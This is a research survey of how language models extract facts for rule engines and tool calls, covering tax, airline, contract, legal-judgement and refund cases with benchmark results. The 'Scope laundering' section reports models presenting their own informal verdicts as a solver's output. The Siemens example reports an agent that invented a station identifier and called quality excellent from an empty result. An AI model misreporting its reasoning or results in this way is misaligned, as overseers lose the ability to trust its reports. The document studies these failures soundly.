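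| GPT-5 | 53 / 13 / 34 | 86 / 9 / 5 | 84 / 6 / 10 |

Every model here did better with gold rules, and some did far better. But in the gold-rule runs, the model also saw the five most similar SARA cases with their gold facts, so the experiment cannot separate the value of the rules from that of the examples.

(Kordjamshidi and colleagues' summary of this work makes the gold-rule results look much worse than they were. It credits GPT-5 with 50 right answers, which is the figure for a stricter run in which a program with gold rules had to match one in which the model wrote the rules itself. With gold rules alone, GPT-5 got 86.)

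DeepSeek-R1, which is trained to reason at length, was worse at extracting facts than DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model built on the same base. With gold rules, R1 got 40 cases right and V3 got 78. Jurayj and colleagues suspect that training for reasoning teaches a model to work through the problem itself when it should only copy the facts into the right form.

Crashes are a poor way to detect misread facts. All eight of GPT-4.1's wrong answers with gold rules came from programs that ran without crashing. Checking whether two answers agree works better, but it still let through five wrong answers because GPT-4.1 reached the same wrong figure twice in each case.

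Sadowski and Chudziak found a similar weakness when the case contradicts itself. They took the case of Alice and Bob's separate returns and added a sentence saying that the couple file jointly. GPT-5 mini still answered $6,621 and gave no sign of a problem. The team created 108 such contradictions and ran each model three times. For the four most accurate models, disagreement between runs exposed only 11–35% of the contradictions. When asked whether the facts were consistent, the same models flagged 75–83%.

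The comparison is a little unfair to repeated sampling, because most of the models ran at a setting that makes their answers nearly identical each time. These models also calculated the tax themselves, without an engine. The result still matters for fact extraction, because a schema with one field for filing status can hold only one of the two statements, and the contradiction is lost before the engine runs unless somebody asks about it first.

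### What a wrong bill costs

Counting errors treats a $10 mistake and a $100,000 mistake as equal. Jurayj and colleagues therefore put a price on each outcome:

| Outcome | Cost |
|---|---|
| The system abstains | $270 |
| The bill is too high | The full overpayment |
| The bill is too low by more than $5,000 or 10% of the correct tax, whichever is larger | 20% of the shortfall |
| Anything else | $0 |

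The $270 is what the average American spends on filing taxes, according to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The 20% is the legal penalty for a "substantial understatement". The average cost over all 100 cases is the break-even price, the lowest fee a company could charge if it had to cover its customers' losses.

In the example above, recording a joint return made Alice's bill $2,239 too low. The mistake costs nothing because the error is under the $5,000 threshold. If the couple had filed jointly and the model had recorded separate returns, the bill would be $2,239 too high, and the mistake would cost $2,239.

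Larger incomes produce much larger losses. In one SARA case in *DeonticBench*, a widow with an income of $236,422 owes $68,844 in tax. If the model drops the last digit and records $23,642, the bill is about $3,851. The shortfall is $64,993, and the penalty is about $12,999, which equals the cost of 48 abstentions. If the model instead adds a digit to the end of her income, the bill is more than $840,000 too high, and the formula counts the full excess as a loss.

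This is why a system with fewer errors can cost more. With gold rules and one sample, GPT-4.1 made 8 errors and had a break-even price of $247.99, while o3 made 13 errors and had a break-even price of $60.26. After subtracting the abstentions, GPT-4.1's errors cost about $2,900 each and o3's about $340. The margin of error on GPT-4.1's price is $342, which is larger than the price itself, so a few cases probably account for most of that price.

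Whether agreement saves money depends on which errors it removes. It cut GPT-4.1's price from $247.99 to $40.08. It reduced GPT-5's errors from 9 to 6 but raised the price from $15.78 to $29.28. The five extra abstentions account for the entire increase, so removing those errors saved nothing. (The paper's discussion attributes the $15.78 to two-sample agreement, but its results table gives that price for a single sample.) GPT-4.1 made no errors when its direct answer also had to match the engine's, but it abstained on 53 cases and the price was $143.10.

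These prices depend heavily on whose losses the formula counts. It assigns no cost to small underpayments, which may suit a tax-preparation company but would not suit the tax authority. In the Eastbrook office, underestimating a claimant's income costs the office money, so the formula would need to include that cost.

The taxpayers in SARA are also unusually rich. A system that always answers $0 has a break-even price of $16,227, and since the penalty is 20%, the average tax bill must be at least $81,000. Among people with ordinary incomes, errors would cost less but abstaining would cost the same, so abstaining would be harder to justify on cost alone.

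### Newer models and harder cases

The *DeonticBench* team took 35 of the hardest SARA tax cases and had models write both the rules and the facts. o3 had the best score in the main results, at 44.4%. Scores were low partly because the team looked for cases that leading models had failed.

The team classified the errors on cases where GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed every time. Wrong facts, such as an incorrect filing status or dependant, caused 42% of the errors on tax amounts when the prompt included examples and 52% when it did not. Wrong rules caused 31% and 35%, respectively. The team counted an error as factual only if the model had the right rule, so the shares for facts would exclude errors that involved both.

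Since then, models have become much better at handling the rules. In *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026), the model could search the statute with software tools instead of receiving all of it in the prompt. GPT-5.2's score on hard tax amounts rose from 30% to 60%, but weaker models got worse, with Qwen3.5-35B falling from 34% to 11%.

The most recent results are stronger still. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law and Order*, had models turn 2025 tax forms and their instructions into code, one function for each box on the form. They ran the code on sample returns, found the boxes with wrong values and had the model rewrite those functions. With GPT-6, the finished code got every box right on the returns held back for testing. GPT-6 completed only 66% of returns correctly when it worked without such code, even with web search. (The reported percentages suggest that the two tests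 used slightly different numbers of returns, so the gap is approximate.)

Encoding the rules may soon be the easy part, at least for tax forms. But Han and colleagues supplied the taxpayer's details as ready-made inputs, so the perfect score does not show whether GPT-6 could have found those details in a folder of payslips and letters.

### How real files differ

*LegalBench* (2023), the collection that includes SARA, describes SARA as a simplified version of real-world cases. One simplification is that the hardest part of the extraction is often already done. The widow's case states her "gross income" in those words, whereas the model had to work out gross income from the Eastbrook letter.

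SARA also depends on assumptions about what its cases leave out. Sadowski and Chudziak asked their six models whether the unaltered cases contained enough information, and 80% of the answers were that something was missing, such as age, blindness or itemised deductions. The gold answers assume that an unmentioned deduction does not exist. That is safe in a case written for a test, but a real taxpayer may have forgotten to mention a deduction.

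SARA uses statutes edited to remove ambiguity, but real tax law still contains plenty of it. Yadamsuren and colleagues discuss a couple who sell their home because the wife's job requires a move, after the husband has lived there for years and the wife for only one. The move entitles them to a partial tax exemption on the profit, and the statute can be read as exempting up to $500,000 or up to $375,000. IRS regulations later settled on the lower figure, but someone working from the statute alone could defend either. A benchmark with one gold answer would mark one of those readings wrong, even if the model had extracted every fact correctly.

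## Airline, contract and workplace rules

A measured fact, such as the weight of a suitcase, has a right value that anyone can check, and a model can copy it from a passenger's message. Whether a message harasses a colleague is a judged fact. The model has to form a view, and careful readers can differ about the same text. Nair and colleagues separate criteria that rest on knowledge, such as a bag's weight, from criteria that rest on belief, such as whether a message is meant to cause harm, and note that most real policies mix them.

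Copying text is one of the easier tasks for a model. In *What Are the Facts?*, Bendová, Knap and colleagues (2025) used Gemini Flash 2.0 to find the passage in Slovak criminal verdicts that sets out what the offender did. Pairs of law students marked the same passage in 400 verdicts and agreed with each other 97% of the time. The model matched their version in 91.75% of cases. A program then replaced the model's text with the exact words of the verdict, which kept invented wording out of the data. On 200 harder verdicts, the match rate was 84%. In most of the remaining failures, the model reported finding nothing, which a person can notice.

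### One pipeline, four sets of rules

Nair and colleagues tested their pipeline on policies covering airline baggage fees, income tax, player trades in the NBA (the American basketball league) and workplace conduct. Claude Opus 4.7 encoded the policies, four weaker open-weight models filled in the schemas, and a solver worked out the decisions.

The first three come from *RuleArena* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024). Its scripts generated the airline and tax cases from random passenger and taxpayer profiles and calculated the answers, so these cases consist almost entirely of measured facts. People who knew the NBA's rules wrote the trade cases by hand.

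Nair and colleagues also had a model reword every case in six ways: longer, paraphrased, with a distraction, with misleading context, in a cheerful tone and in a frustrated tone. A second model checked that the meaning had not changed. Each cell below gives accuracy on the original wording, then on the rewordings. "Direct" means the model read the whole policy and answered by itself, with no worked example.

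| Model | Airline | NBA | Tax | Workplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B, pipeline | 1.00 / 0.98 | 0.48 / 0.46 | 0.31 / 0.29 | 0.96 / 0.93 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, direct | 0.38 / 0.27 | 0.25 / 0.22 | 0.07 / 0.00 | 0.95 / 0.94 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B, pipeline | 0.94 / 0.93 | 0.50 / 0.48 | 0.31 / 0.29 | 0.94 / 0.93 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B, direct | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.39 / 0.39 | 0.02 / 0.00 | 0.96 / 0.94 |
| Llama-3.3 70B, pipeline | 0.97 / 0.94 | 0.49 / 0.47 | 0.31 / 0.24 | 0.97 / 0.94 |
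| Llama-3.3 70B, direct | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.27 / 0.26 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.96 / 0.93 |
| Granite-4.1 8B, pipeline | 0.61 / 0.62 | 0.36 / 0.37 | 0.31 / 0.26 | 0.93 / 0.90 |
| Granite-4.1 8B, direct | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.32 / 0.34 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.96 / 0.95 |

The airline column is the strongest evidence for the design. Baggage rules have many small conditions that models miss. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a bag is both overweight (a $200 fee) and oversize ($30). The airline charges only the higher fee, but the model added the two. An engine that has this rule applies it every time, and three of the four models could supply nearly all the facts the engine needed.

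The margin over rival methods is probably smaller than it looks. Nair and colleagues give 0.40 as the best airline score for models that write a new program for each case. That figure comes from *DeonticBench* and is for runs without worked examples on the 80 hardest airline cases. With examples, o3 scored 90.8% on those cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 85.8%. The direct comparison is also confounded, because Opus 4.7 interpreted the policy for the pipeline, while much weaker models had to interpret it themselves in the direct runs.

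Even baggage rules needed some judgement from whoever encoded them. In 94 of the 300 airline cases, the solver found two or three admissible answers because it was unclear which of a passenger's bags counted as the free one. The team told the solver to pick the cheapest answer.

### A foreign city and a wrong digit

The paper shows four extraction errors, all by Granite, the smallest model. In the airline case, a passenger flies from Wuhan to Portland. The `route` field should read "China", but Granite wrote "U.S.", and the engine charged $2,249 instead of $2,314. Granite made the same mistake with Toronto, Tokyo and Nagoya. The passenger's message names a city but the schema requires a region, so the model has to infer the region. A table of airports could supply it without a model.

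In the tax case, the taxpayer's gross receipts were $29,314, but Granite wrote 29,114. According to the paper, this $200 error passed through the schedules for business profit and self-employment tax and changed the final result by $1,956. That is hard to believe, because even at the top federal rates, the two taxes on $200 come to roughly $100. Most of the $1,956 must have another source, such as a threshold in the rules, a second wrong field or a fault in the encoded program.

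The NBA error is the most worrying of the four. A player had an old contract at $16 million a year and was signing a new one at $30 million. Granite entered the new salary in the field for the old contract, so the engine missed a breach of the salary rules, which is a fail-open error. The quotation check that Handschuh and colleagues use would not catch this, because $30 million does appear in the text as the new salary, though it would catch the wrong tax digit, since "29,114" appears nowhere in the text.

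The last error concerns a staff reminder that using vape pens before meetings breaks the rules. Nair and colleagues say that Granite reacted to the keywords and missed that the writer was forbidding the conduct, so a safe message came out as unsafe. (The value they print for the field on substance abuse is `false`, which would be the right answer. Either the value or the explanation must be a slip.)

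### Why every model scored 0.31 on tax

The tax score looks even stranger when broken down by difficulty, because the pipeline got the same number of cases right at each level with all four extracting models. Out of 100 cases per level, it got 58, 28 and 7 right as the levels got harder and added more tax forms. Even Granite, which lagged far behind on airline fees, matched the other models here.

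The cases contain enough information to do better. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, o1-preview, a 2024 model, read the tax rules directly and scored 72, 28 and 19. The three newer models that Xiao and Cai tested got most of the 300 cases right, while the pipeline got 93 right.

So the ceiling almost certainly comes from what all four models shared: the encoded rules, the schema and the code that converts between them. Nair and colleagues do not name the gaps in their encoded policies, but a missing form would produce this pattern. A missing rounding step might too, because they counted an answer as right only if it matched the key exactly.

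Granite's misread digit fits this explanation. It occurred at the hardest level, where Granite's total was 7, the same as every other model's, so it probably affected a case that the rules were already getting wrong. Misreading does affect the scores once the wording changes. The tax scores then differ by model, from 0.24 for Llama to 0.29 for GPT-OSS and Qwen.

A script generated each case from a known profile, so the team could settle the matter by giving the engine the true profile and skipping the model. If the score stayed at 0.31, that would rule out misreading. The paper reports no such run, and without one we can learn very little about fact extraction from the tax column. The NBA column has a milder version of the problem. Nair and colleagues attribute its low scores to harder extraction, but the three larger models all score 0.41 on the hardest trades, which again suggests a shared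 limit.

Benchmarks can also understate the extraction problem by giving models facts that have already been extracted. *DeonticBench* sorted the errors that three leading models made on its hardest cases, and found that wrong facts caused none of the errors on housing law and at most 11.5% of those on immigration appeals. But the housing questions average only 23 tokens, which leaves little room for case facts. For the immigration appeals, GPT-5 mini wrote a facts-only summary of each decision, which people revised before testing. *ANNOTARES* (2026), a new benchmark for legal extraction, tests whether models can find the conditions and consequences in German statutes. This helps with encoding rules, but it doesn't test whether models can extract the facts of a case.

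### Contract clauses and unstated assumptions

Contracts contain few numbers to copy, and much of their meaning depends on what a reader takes for granted. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, studied this with ContractNLI, a dataset built from 607 real non-disclosure agreements. Each item pairs a passage with a statement. The original labels followed ordinary legal interpretation, so the team relabelled 400 items by strict logic. If `P` is the passage and `H` the statement:

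- `H` is entailed if `P` and `not H` cannot both be true.
- `H` is contradicted if `P` and `H` cannot both be true.
- Everything else is neutral.

Suppose a passage allows the recipient to use confidential information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". Under the strict definition, the claim that the recipient may not use it for purposes other than those stated in the agreement is neutral, because the passage doesn't say that the agreement states the purpose of disclosure. Many readers would say that the claim follows.

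The relabelling moved 71 items from entailed to neutral, and 14 the other way. Two annotators agreed on 81% of items, below the 97% for the Slovak verdicts. They disagreed mostly about whether a statement was entailed or neutral, and a logician settled those cases. The team then added variants, many of which supplied the missing assumption, bringing the total to 610 items.

Five models classified the items directly. They also translated each item into logical formulas for Z3, a solver that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true together. The table gives the two most common errors as a percentage of all items.

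| Model | Neutral called entailed, direct | Neutral called entailed, solver | Entailed called neutral, direct | Entailed called neutral, solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.3 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.1 | 1.1 | 9.8 | 21.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 17.4 | 8.2 | 6.5 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 25.9 | 12.6 | 1.3 | 14.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.4 | 11.3 | 4.2 | 27.3 |

(The solver figures for Claude and Llama do not add up to the accuracy the paper reports for them, so the other three rows are safer to rely on.)

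When the models answered directly, all five added an assumption more often than they missed an entailment. When they used the solver, all five missed an entailment more often than they added an assumption, because the solver can't use a premise that was never written as a formula. Suppose a gate lets an agent share a document only if the contract permits it. Labeling a neutral clause as entailed would then be a fail-open error, letting the agent share the document without the contract's permission, while labeling an entailed clause as neutral would block the document or send the question to a person.

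The solver offers less protection than this suggests, because the model writes its formulas. The detailed prompt included an instruction to spell out a contract's background assumptions, and the models sometimes made these up. One translation of a clause about returning materials on request added permissions and obligations that survive the contract, though the clause mentions neither. The solver then treats the additions as given. In a separate run, the models received the same prompt but answered directly, and all five labelled more neutral items as entailed than they had with the plain guidelines. For Llama, the rate rose from 30.4% to 42.9%. Asking a model to state its assumptions may encourage it to make more of them.

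Whether all of these are errors depends on the standard. The dataset originally labelled the 71 relabelled items as entailed, so a model that called them entailed would have been right by the original labels. A firm that wants its contracts read as lawyers read them might prefer those labels.

### Scope laundering

Wang and colleagues also had the model write the formulas and give the verdict itself, with instructions to get the verdict by running the solver. They ran the solver separately on the same formulas and compared the results. In many cases, the model presented "entailed" or "contradicted" as the solver's result when the solver actually returned "neutral". Wang and colleagues call this scope laundering, which means presenting an informal judgement as the output of formal reasoning.

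All five models did this, at rates from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen, though Qwen's rate falls to 28.6% when items with invalid solver code are excluded. The reverse happened in 0.7% to 4.4% of cases, where the solver correctly reached a firm conclusion that the model missed.

Accuracy scores reward the habit.

| Model | Direct | Model's verdict on the formulas | Solver's verdict | No valid solver code |
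|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

Every model's own verdicts scored higher than those of the solver it was supposed to be running. Part of the gap arises because the solver gets no credit for an item when the model's code is still invalid after three rounds of repair. But Claude had no invalid code, and its own verdicts still scored 8.5 points higher than the solver's. Anyone choosing a system on accuracy alone would therefore pick one whose verdicts don't always come from its formal reasoning.

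The rates do not show that the models meant to mislead anyone, because a model that wrongly guesses what the solver would return leaves the same record. Laundering cannot happen in the Eastbrook office, where ordinary code passes the facts to the engine and the engine records which conditions it tested. In practice, the danger is that an agent might call the engine and report the outcome in its own words. A log entry such as "the engine found the income limit met" would then be one more unverified fact from the model.

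### Who decides what is "reasonable"?

Suppose Eastbrook accepts late claims from people with a reasonable excuse. The rule is easy to encode:

`accept if on_time or reasonable_excuse`

On one view, this encoding accomplishes almost nothing. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) argues that legislators use words such as "reasonable" and "fair" to leave the decision to a court, and that nobody can break these words down into well-defined factors. As with a field for harmful messages, whoever fills in `reasonable_excuse` has decided the claim, but their judgement appears in the engine's log as if it were a fact that had been looked up.

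The hearsay results from Sadowski and Chudziak support this view. Under the US rule, hearsay is a statement made out of court and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. A witness's testimony that Susan told her Tom was in town is hearsay if a lawyer offers it to prove that Tom was in town. If Arthur told Bill in English that he thought Mary robbed the bank, and the statement is offered to prove that Arthur knew English, it is not hearsay. One of the fields the model fills in is whether the statement is offered to prove what it asserts, which is nearly the whole question. With identical rules and field descriptions, the F1 score ranged from 58.3% with Claude 4.5 Haiku to 86.4% with GPT-5 Mini. The average over eleven models was 75.9% with the engine and 76.4% when the models were simply told to reason step by step.

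Sadowski and Chudziak also tried a task that no rule can settle, diagnosing respiratory infections from symptoms. The pipeline scored 0.145, against 0.979 for a prompt with a few examples. They report that the model extracted the symptoms correctly. But several illnesses share symptoms, so the listed criteria could not identify the right one.

The opposing view is that naming the field still helps, because people can see the judgement, dispute it and change it. The best evidence is in *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (von Cossel, 2026), which applies the German law on incitement to hatred to social media posts. A post is illegal only if it attacks someone in a way the law lists, is aimed at a protected group or its members, and is suited to disturbing the public peace. The model answers a separate yes-or-no question for each element, using guidance from court decisions and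 legal commentaries, and a fixed logic tree combines the answers.

With the three best models, 80–86% of the posts the system flagged were illegal according to the annotators, and the system caught 82–89% of the illegal posts. When the same models received the definitions and the logic in one long prompt, only 34–49% of flagged posts were illegal. Most of the models prompted this way flagged posts denying the Holocaust, which a different subsection covers. Asking separate questions apparently stopped the models from treating "offensive" as "illegal under this provision". It also means that if a court changes its view of what disturbs the public peace, an expert only has to rewrite the guidance for that element.

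The other three models tell a different story. With the same tree and the same guidance, GPT-5 mini caught only 14% of the illegal posts, while DeepSeek V3 caught 91% but was wrong about more than half of those it flagged. A single mistaken "no" on a required element defeats the whole case, as von Cossel acknowledges. The main results also leave out 132 posts on which the two lay annotators disagreed, and those are the posts where judgement matters most. On a sample of 102 that an expert had labelled, precision for GPT-4o fell from 0.83 to 0.62, though only nine of those posts were illegal. (Von Cossel is affiliated with the company behind the method, and refined the tree on about 50 other posts before the test.)

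Some designs leave the judgement open instead of forcing a yes or no. *XAI-LAW* (2026) distinguishes robbery from snatch theft by how closely the stolen object clung to the victim's body. Its program gives a separate outcome for each possible degree of closeness. If a photograph shows a gap between the handbag and the victim's waist, the user adds that fact, which rules out some of the outcomes. Wang and colleagues propose something similar for contracts. When the solver returns "neutral", it would show a lawyer the smallest set of assumptions that would change the answer, and the lawyer would decide whether to accept them. For Eastbrook, this would mean asking an official "Does a hospital stay excuse a two-week delay?" and recording the reply.

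*Closing the Loop* (2026) suggests that a program could check the quality of legal reasoning even where it may be unable to settle how a rule applies. For instance, it could check whether a judgement that balances several rights discusses all of them. The paper illustrates doubtful cases with the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a rule against vehicles in a park, which clearly covers cars but leaves doubt about toy cars or a tank on a war memorial.

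The model does make the decision when it fills in `reasonable_excuse`, and the engine does not make that decision more accurate. Naming the judgement can still help a reviewer, but how much depends on how finely the schema divides it. A reviewer learns only the verdict from a field called `illegal`, but can see which part to dispute when the German offence is split into its three elements. Von Cossel adds that the tree moves bias into the choice of elements and guidance rather than removing it, though there it is at least written down.

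There is much less evidence that people can correct these judgements. None of these studies measured how many errors reviewers caught when given the filled-in fields. In April 2026, a reviewer for the journal *Semantic Web* asked Sadowski and Chudziak for at least one worked example of a failure in which the recorded fields help to find the mistake. The January version of their paper contains no such example.

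## Studies of wrong arguments in tool calls

As with the Eastbrook payment call, a gate treats the arguments that the model fills in as facts. Suppose a shop lets its agent refund damaged goods up to £50:

`allow if reason == "damaged" and amount <= 50`

A customer writes:

> The kettle in order 48213 arrived with a crack in it, so I'd like my £24 back. The toaster in order 48231 is great, by the way, and well worth the £42.

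The agent then issues this call:

`refund(order_id="48231", amount=42.00, reason="damaged")`

The order number and the amount both belong to the toaster. The call falsely implies that the customer is owed £42 for it, but the gate never reads the email, so it cannot detect the error.

### What a schema check catches

Most systems check a call against the tool's schema before running it. *Gecko* (2026), which describes a simulated environment for agents, lists the usual tests. The call must include every required field and no unknown ones. Each value must have the right type and meet any constraints on range, length, pattern or permitted values. Here is how the refund tool might handle six versions of the call.

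| Call | Schema check |
|---|---|
| `refund(order_id="48213", reason="damaged")` | Fails: no amount |
| `refund(order_id="48213", amount="full price", reason="damaged")` | Fails: amount is not a number |
| `refund(order_id="48213", amount=24.00, reason="cracked")` | Fails: reason is not on the list |
| `refund(order_id="48213", amount=24.00, reason="damaged", urgent=true)` | Fails: no such field |
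| `give_money_back(order_id="48213", amount=24.00)` | Fails: no such tool |
| `refund(order_id="48231", amount=42.00, reason="damaged")` | Passes |

Only the last of these errors reaches the gate. Older classifications mostly sort errors by what is wrong with the output. ToolScan (2024) has seven error types, which *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) lists in its review of agent failures. For a gate, sorting errors by what can catch them is more useful.

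In *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, Iyer (2026) checks tool calls against a schema and proves that some errors will pass any such check. If an agent calls one tool with arguments meant for another that happen to fit, the call is identical to a valid one. The same reasoning applies to the refund, since a customer with a broken toaster would have produced exactly the same call. Of 400 scripted calls with borrowed arguments, 61 (15%) passed the check. On a second set of tools, modelled on a public benchmark, only 1.5% passed, probably because those tools shared fewer field names.

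### Which errors are most common

*PluginEval* (Xu, Julius and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 3,000 requests in Chinese, covering 63 tools. The model had to make one or more calls with the right arguments in 2,500 of the requests, and make no call in the other 500. A language model compared each call with an answer key and assigned each failed request to exactly one category.

The first two columns below come from the paper. In the third, the argument errors are recalculated as a share of the requests where the model made all the required calls.

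| Model | Missed a required call | Wrong arguments | Wrong arguments, if no call was missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.7% | 17.1% | 25.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.0% | 18.5% | 21.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.7% | 17.4% | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18.3% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.3% | 20.9% | 27.6% |

GPT-5.4 has the lowest rate of wrong arguments in the second column and the second highest in the third. Its rate in the second column is low because a third of its requests had already failed for another reason. The third column is closer to what a gate would receive, because a gate receives only the calls that the agent makes.

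For every model, about half of the argument errors involved times and dates, such as searching a range of days when the user asked about a single day. These errors matter for rule engines because many written rules contain deadlines, and a schema check passes any date in the right format. Missing arguments and other wrong values each affected roughly 4–6% of requests.

These rates depend heavily on the mix of cases. When Xu and colleagues raised the share of easy requests from 40% to 60%, wrong arguments fell to between 8% and 12%. The judging model's labels are also imperfect. Three human reviewers confirmed between 88% and 93% of the argument errors it reported.

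The best evidence on schema checks comes from how the team built the benchmark. Candidate calls had to fit the schema, run without errors and pass a check that their content matched the request. Without that last check, the false-positive rate rose from 0% to 78%, because calls that fit the schema and ran without errors often returned something irrelevant.

Other studies disagree about how much of the problem a schema could catch. *Agent Seer* (2026), which generates test scenarios from tool specifications, sorted 360 faulty records by their worst argument problem. This was an inaccurate value in 223 records, a wrong type in 31 and a wrong field name in 11. But *ParaRecover* (2026) lists wrong types, which are easy to catch, among the most frequent errors in real runs, along with invalid values and redundant or missing calls. It also found fewer errors of all kinds in larger models.

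### Values that nobody supplied

The refund agent had access to the right figures but chose the wrong ones. In other cases, the right figure isn't available.

Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, sorted argument failures into five types after reading an agent's runs:

- **Missing information:** the model leaves out something the task needs.
- **Redundant information:** it adds a restriction that the user never asked for, such as a limit on the number of results.
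- **Hallucinated name:** it invents a field.
- **Task deviation:** the value has nothing wrong with its form but doesn't match the request.
- **Specification mismatch:** the value breaks the tool's rules on type, range or format.

A schema check catches invented fields and most specification mismatches. It catches missing information only if the field is mandatory, and it generally doesn't catch the other two types.

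The team then took 600 runs for each of four models and altered each run in 15 ways, changing the tool's documentation, the user's request or the output of earlier tools. The models are old (GPT-4o mini is one of them), so the rates are weak evidence about current systems, but the pattern is still useful. After the team deleted one detail from the request, the models produced task deviations in 42–59% of runs but left out needed information in only 3–10%. They mostly filled the gap instead. The rate of invented field names stayed below 4% for every change.

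Some of those deviations had causes other than the deletion. Changing the naming style in a tool's output, which removes no information, gave deviation rates of 19–20% for the two GPT models. Some of that is probably ordinary variation between runs. The deletion still raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 19% to 58%.

*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) measured invented values more directly and kept them separate from calls to the wrong tool. A second model played a user who revealed a request bit by bit, while a hidden checklist recorded what the user had disclosed. If the user had said only "I want to fly to Sydney", the checklist marked the destination as known and the departure city and date as unknown. If the tested model included a date in a booking at that point, the date was an ungrounded argument.

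The agent was Qwen3-4B, a small model. A person checked all the labels used in the evaluation.

| Test set | Correct and grounded | Ungrounded argument | Wrong tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios like those in training (303 calls) | 41.6% | 35.0% | 23.4% |
| Scenarios with real-world APIs (522 calls) | 76.2% | 20.7% | 3.1% |

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh chose scenarios that would provoke invention and made their simulated user deliberately vague, so one should not expect a third of calls to be ungrounded in ordinary use. It is more telling that the model omitted an argument in fewer than 0.2% of its runs. The schema check would have caught an omission. If a model fills every field whether or not it has the information, making a field mandatory may only replace an error that the check can catch with one that it can't.

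### An empty result read as "no failures"

Invented identifiers are a special case because a database usually accepts them without returning an error. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes an example from the development of a factory analytics system at Siemens. Someone asked the agent for quality trends at the bonding station. The agent queried station `BOND-1`, but the station's identifier was `S4`. The query returned no rows, which the agent took to mean that there were no failures. It reported that quality was excellent, but the bonding station had the highest rate of defect reports on the line that week.

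Every step in this chain after the first worked correctly. The database correctly returned no records for `BOND-1`. A rule such as `ship if not open_defects` would have passed the parts, for the same reason that the Eastbrook office paid the claimant whose fuel grant the model missed.

Chethan then ran an experiment with simulated data from six industries. Qwen3-32B answered 72 ordinary questions, each of which required one tool call. When the tools accepted any text as an identifier, the model invented 31 of the 72 identifiers, or 43%. The rate was between 33% and 50% in every industry. Only 14 calls returned correct results. (The account of the rest is inconsistent. Chethan's table lists 27 empty results as a separate group with valid queries, while the text attributes 27 empty results to the invented identifiers and database errors to the other four.)

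The 43% reflects the tools as much as the model. The questions used everyday names like "bonding station", and the free-text version apparently gave the model no list of identifiers, so nobody could have worked out `S4` from them. Chethan describes even the 14 successes as cases where the model happened to guess right, so they were ungrounded too. A stronger model would also lack the identifiers, though it might ask for the list before querying anything.

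### What constrained output and closed lists leave behind

Developers can prevent schema errors with constrained decoding, in which software blocks every token that would break the schema as the model writes its call. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested this on five small models and 14 tasks. Every model produced valid output on all 14 tasks with constrained decoding, compared with 11 to 14 tasks without it.

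Some wrong values also disappeared. Two models had been writing receipt prices as text, such as "$4.98", and when the software forced them to write numbers, the numbers were correct. But on a task that required a web search and then an email, Qwen3-0.6B made only the search, with or without the constraint. The schema required at least one call, so the search alone satisfied it. Llama 3.2 1B made both calls and got full marks for an email whose body was only "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

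That last score results from a fault in the test. Chavan gave half the marks for choosing the right functions, half for including the required arguments, and none for the arguments' values. The 94–100% accuracy reported for the faster of the two constraint methods therefore overstates its accuracy on tool calls.

Constraints also reduced calls to nonexistent tools when Iyer gave ten models prompts designed to provoke bad calls. The models called such tools three times in total when the interface enforced the schema, and 34 times when they wrote free-form JSON, a common text format for structured data.

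A closed list restricts a field to named values. In Chethan's experiment, lists of valid identifiers, supplied with information about each station, eliminated invented identifiers, and all 72 calls returned correct results. Chethan didn't test the lists and the station information separately, but expects that the lists alone would have removed most of the invented identifiers.

A closed list probably does prevent invented values, but the model can still choose the wrong station. If the list runs from `S1` to `S6` and doesn't show which station does the bonding, the model may pick `S3`. The query would then return real defect figures for the riveting station, which are harder to recognise as a mistake than an empty table. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) reports a call in which every argument satisfied the schema, but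 the model had picked the wrong one of the permitted values. A list that labels its entries and includes "unknown" would at least give the model an alternative to guessing.

### Asking a second model

A developer can have another model judge whether each value that fits the schema is right. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven such judges and found that they relied heavily on whether the value appeared in the text they were given.

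In one case, an agent correctly took a vehicle's ID from a long list of search results. The judges saw only the first 1,000 characters of the results, and the ID came later, so all four judges reported for this case rejected the ID. Deployed agents often shorten old results in a similar way. On a benchmark of multi-step tasks, the seven judges accepted correct values 56 to 81 percentage points less often when the source was hidden than when it was visible.

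Missing information is only part of the explanation. On another benchmark, where nothing was cut, judges also tended not to accept default values that the tool's description specified but the user hadn't mentioned.

A more worrying test used 257 cases in which the judge could see a wrong value but not the right one. Ma and colleagues measured performance with AUROC, the chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct value above a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The four judges scored between 0.92 and 1.00 when the right value was visible, and between 0.40 and 0.49 when it was hidden. With the right value hidden, they did worse than guessing because they tended to give the visible wrong value a higher score.

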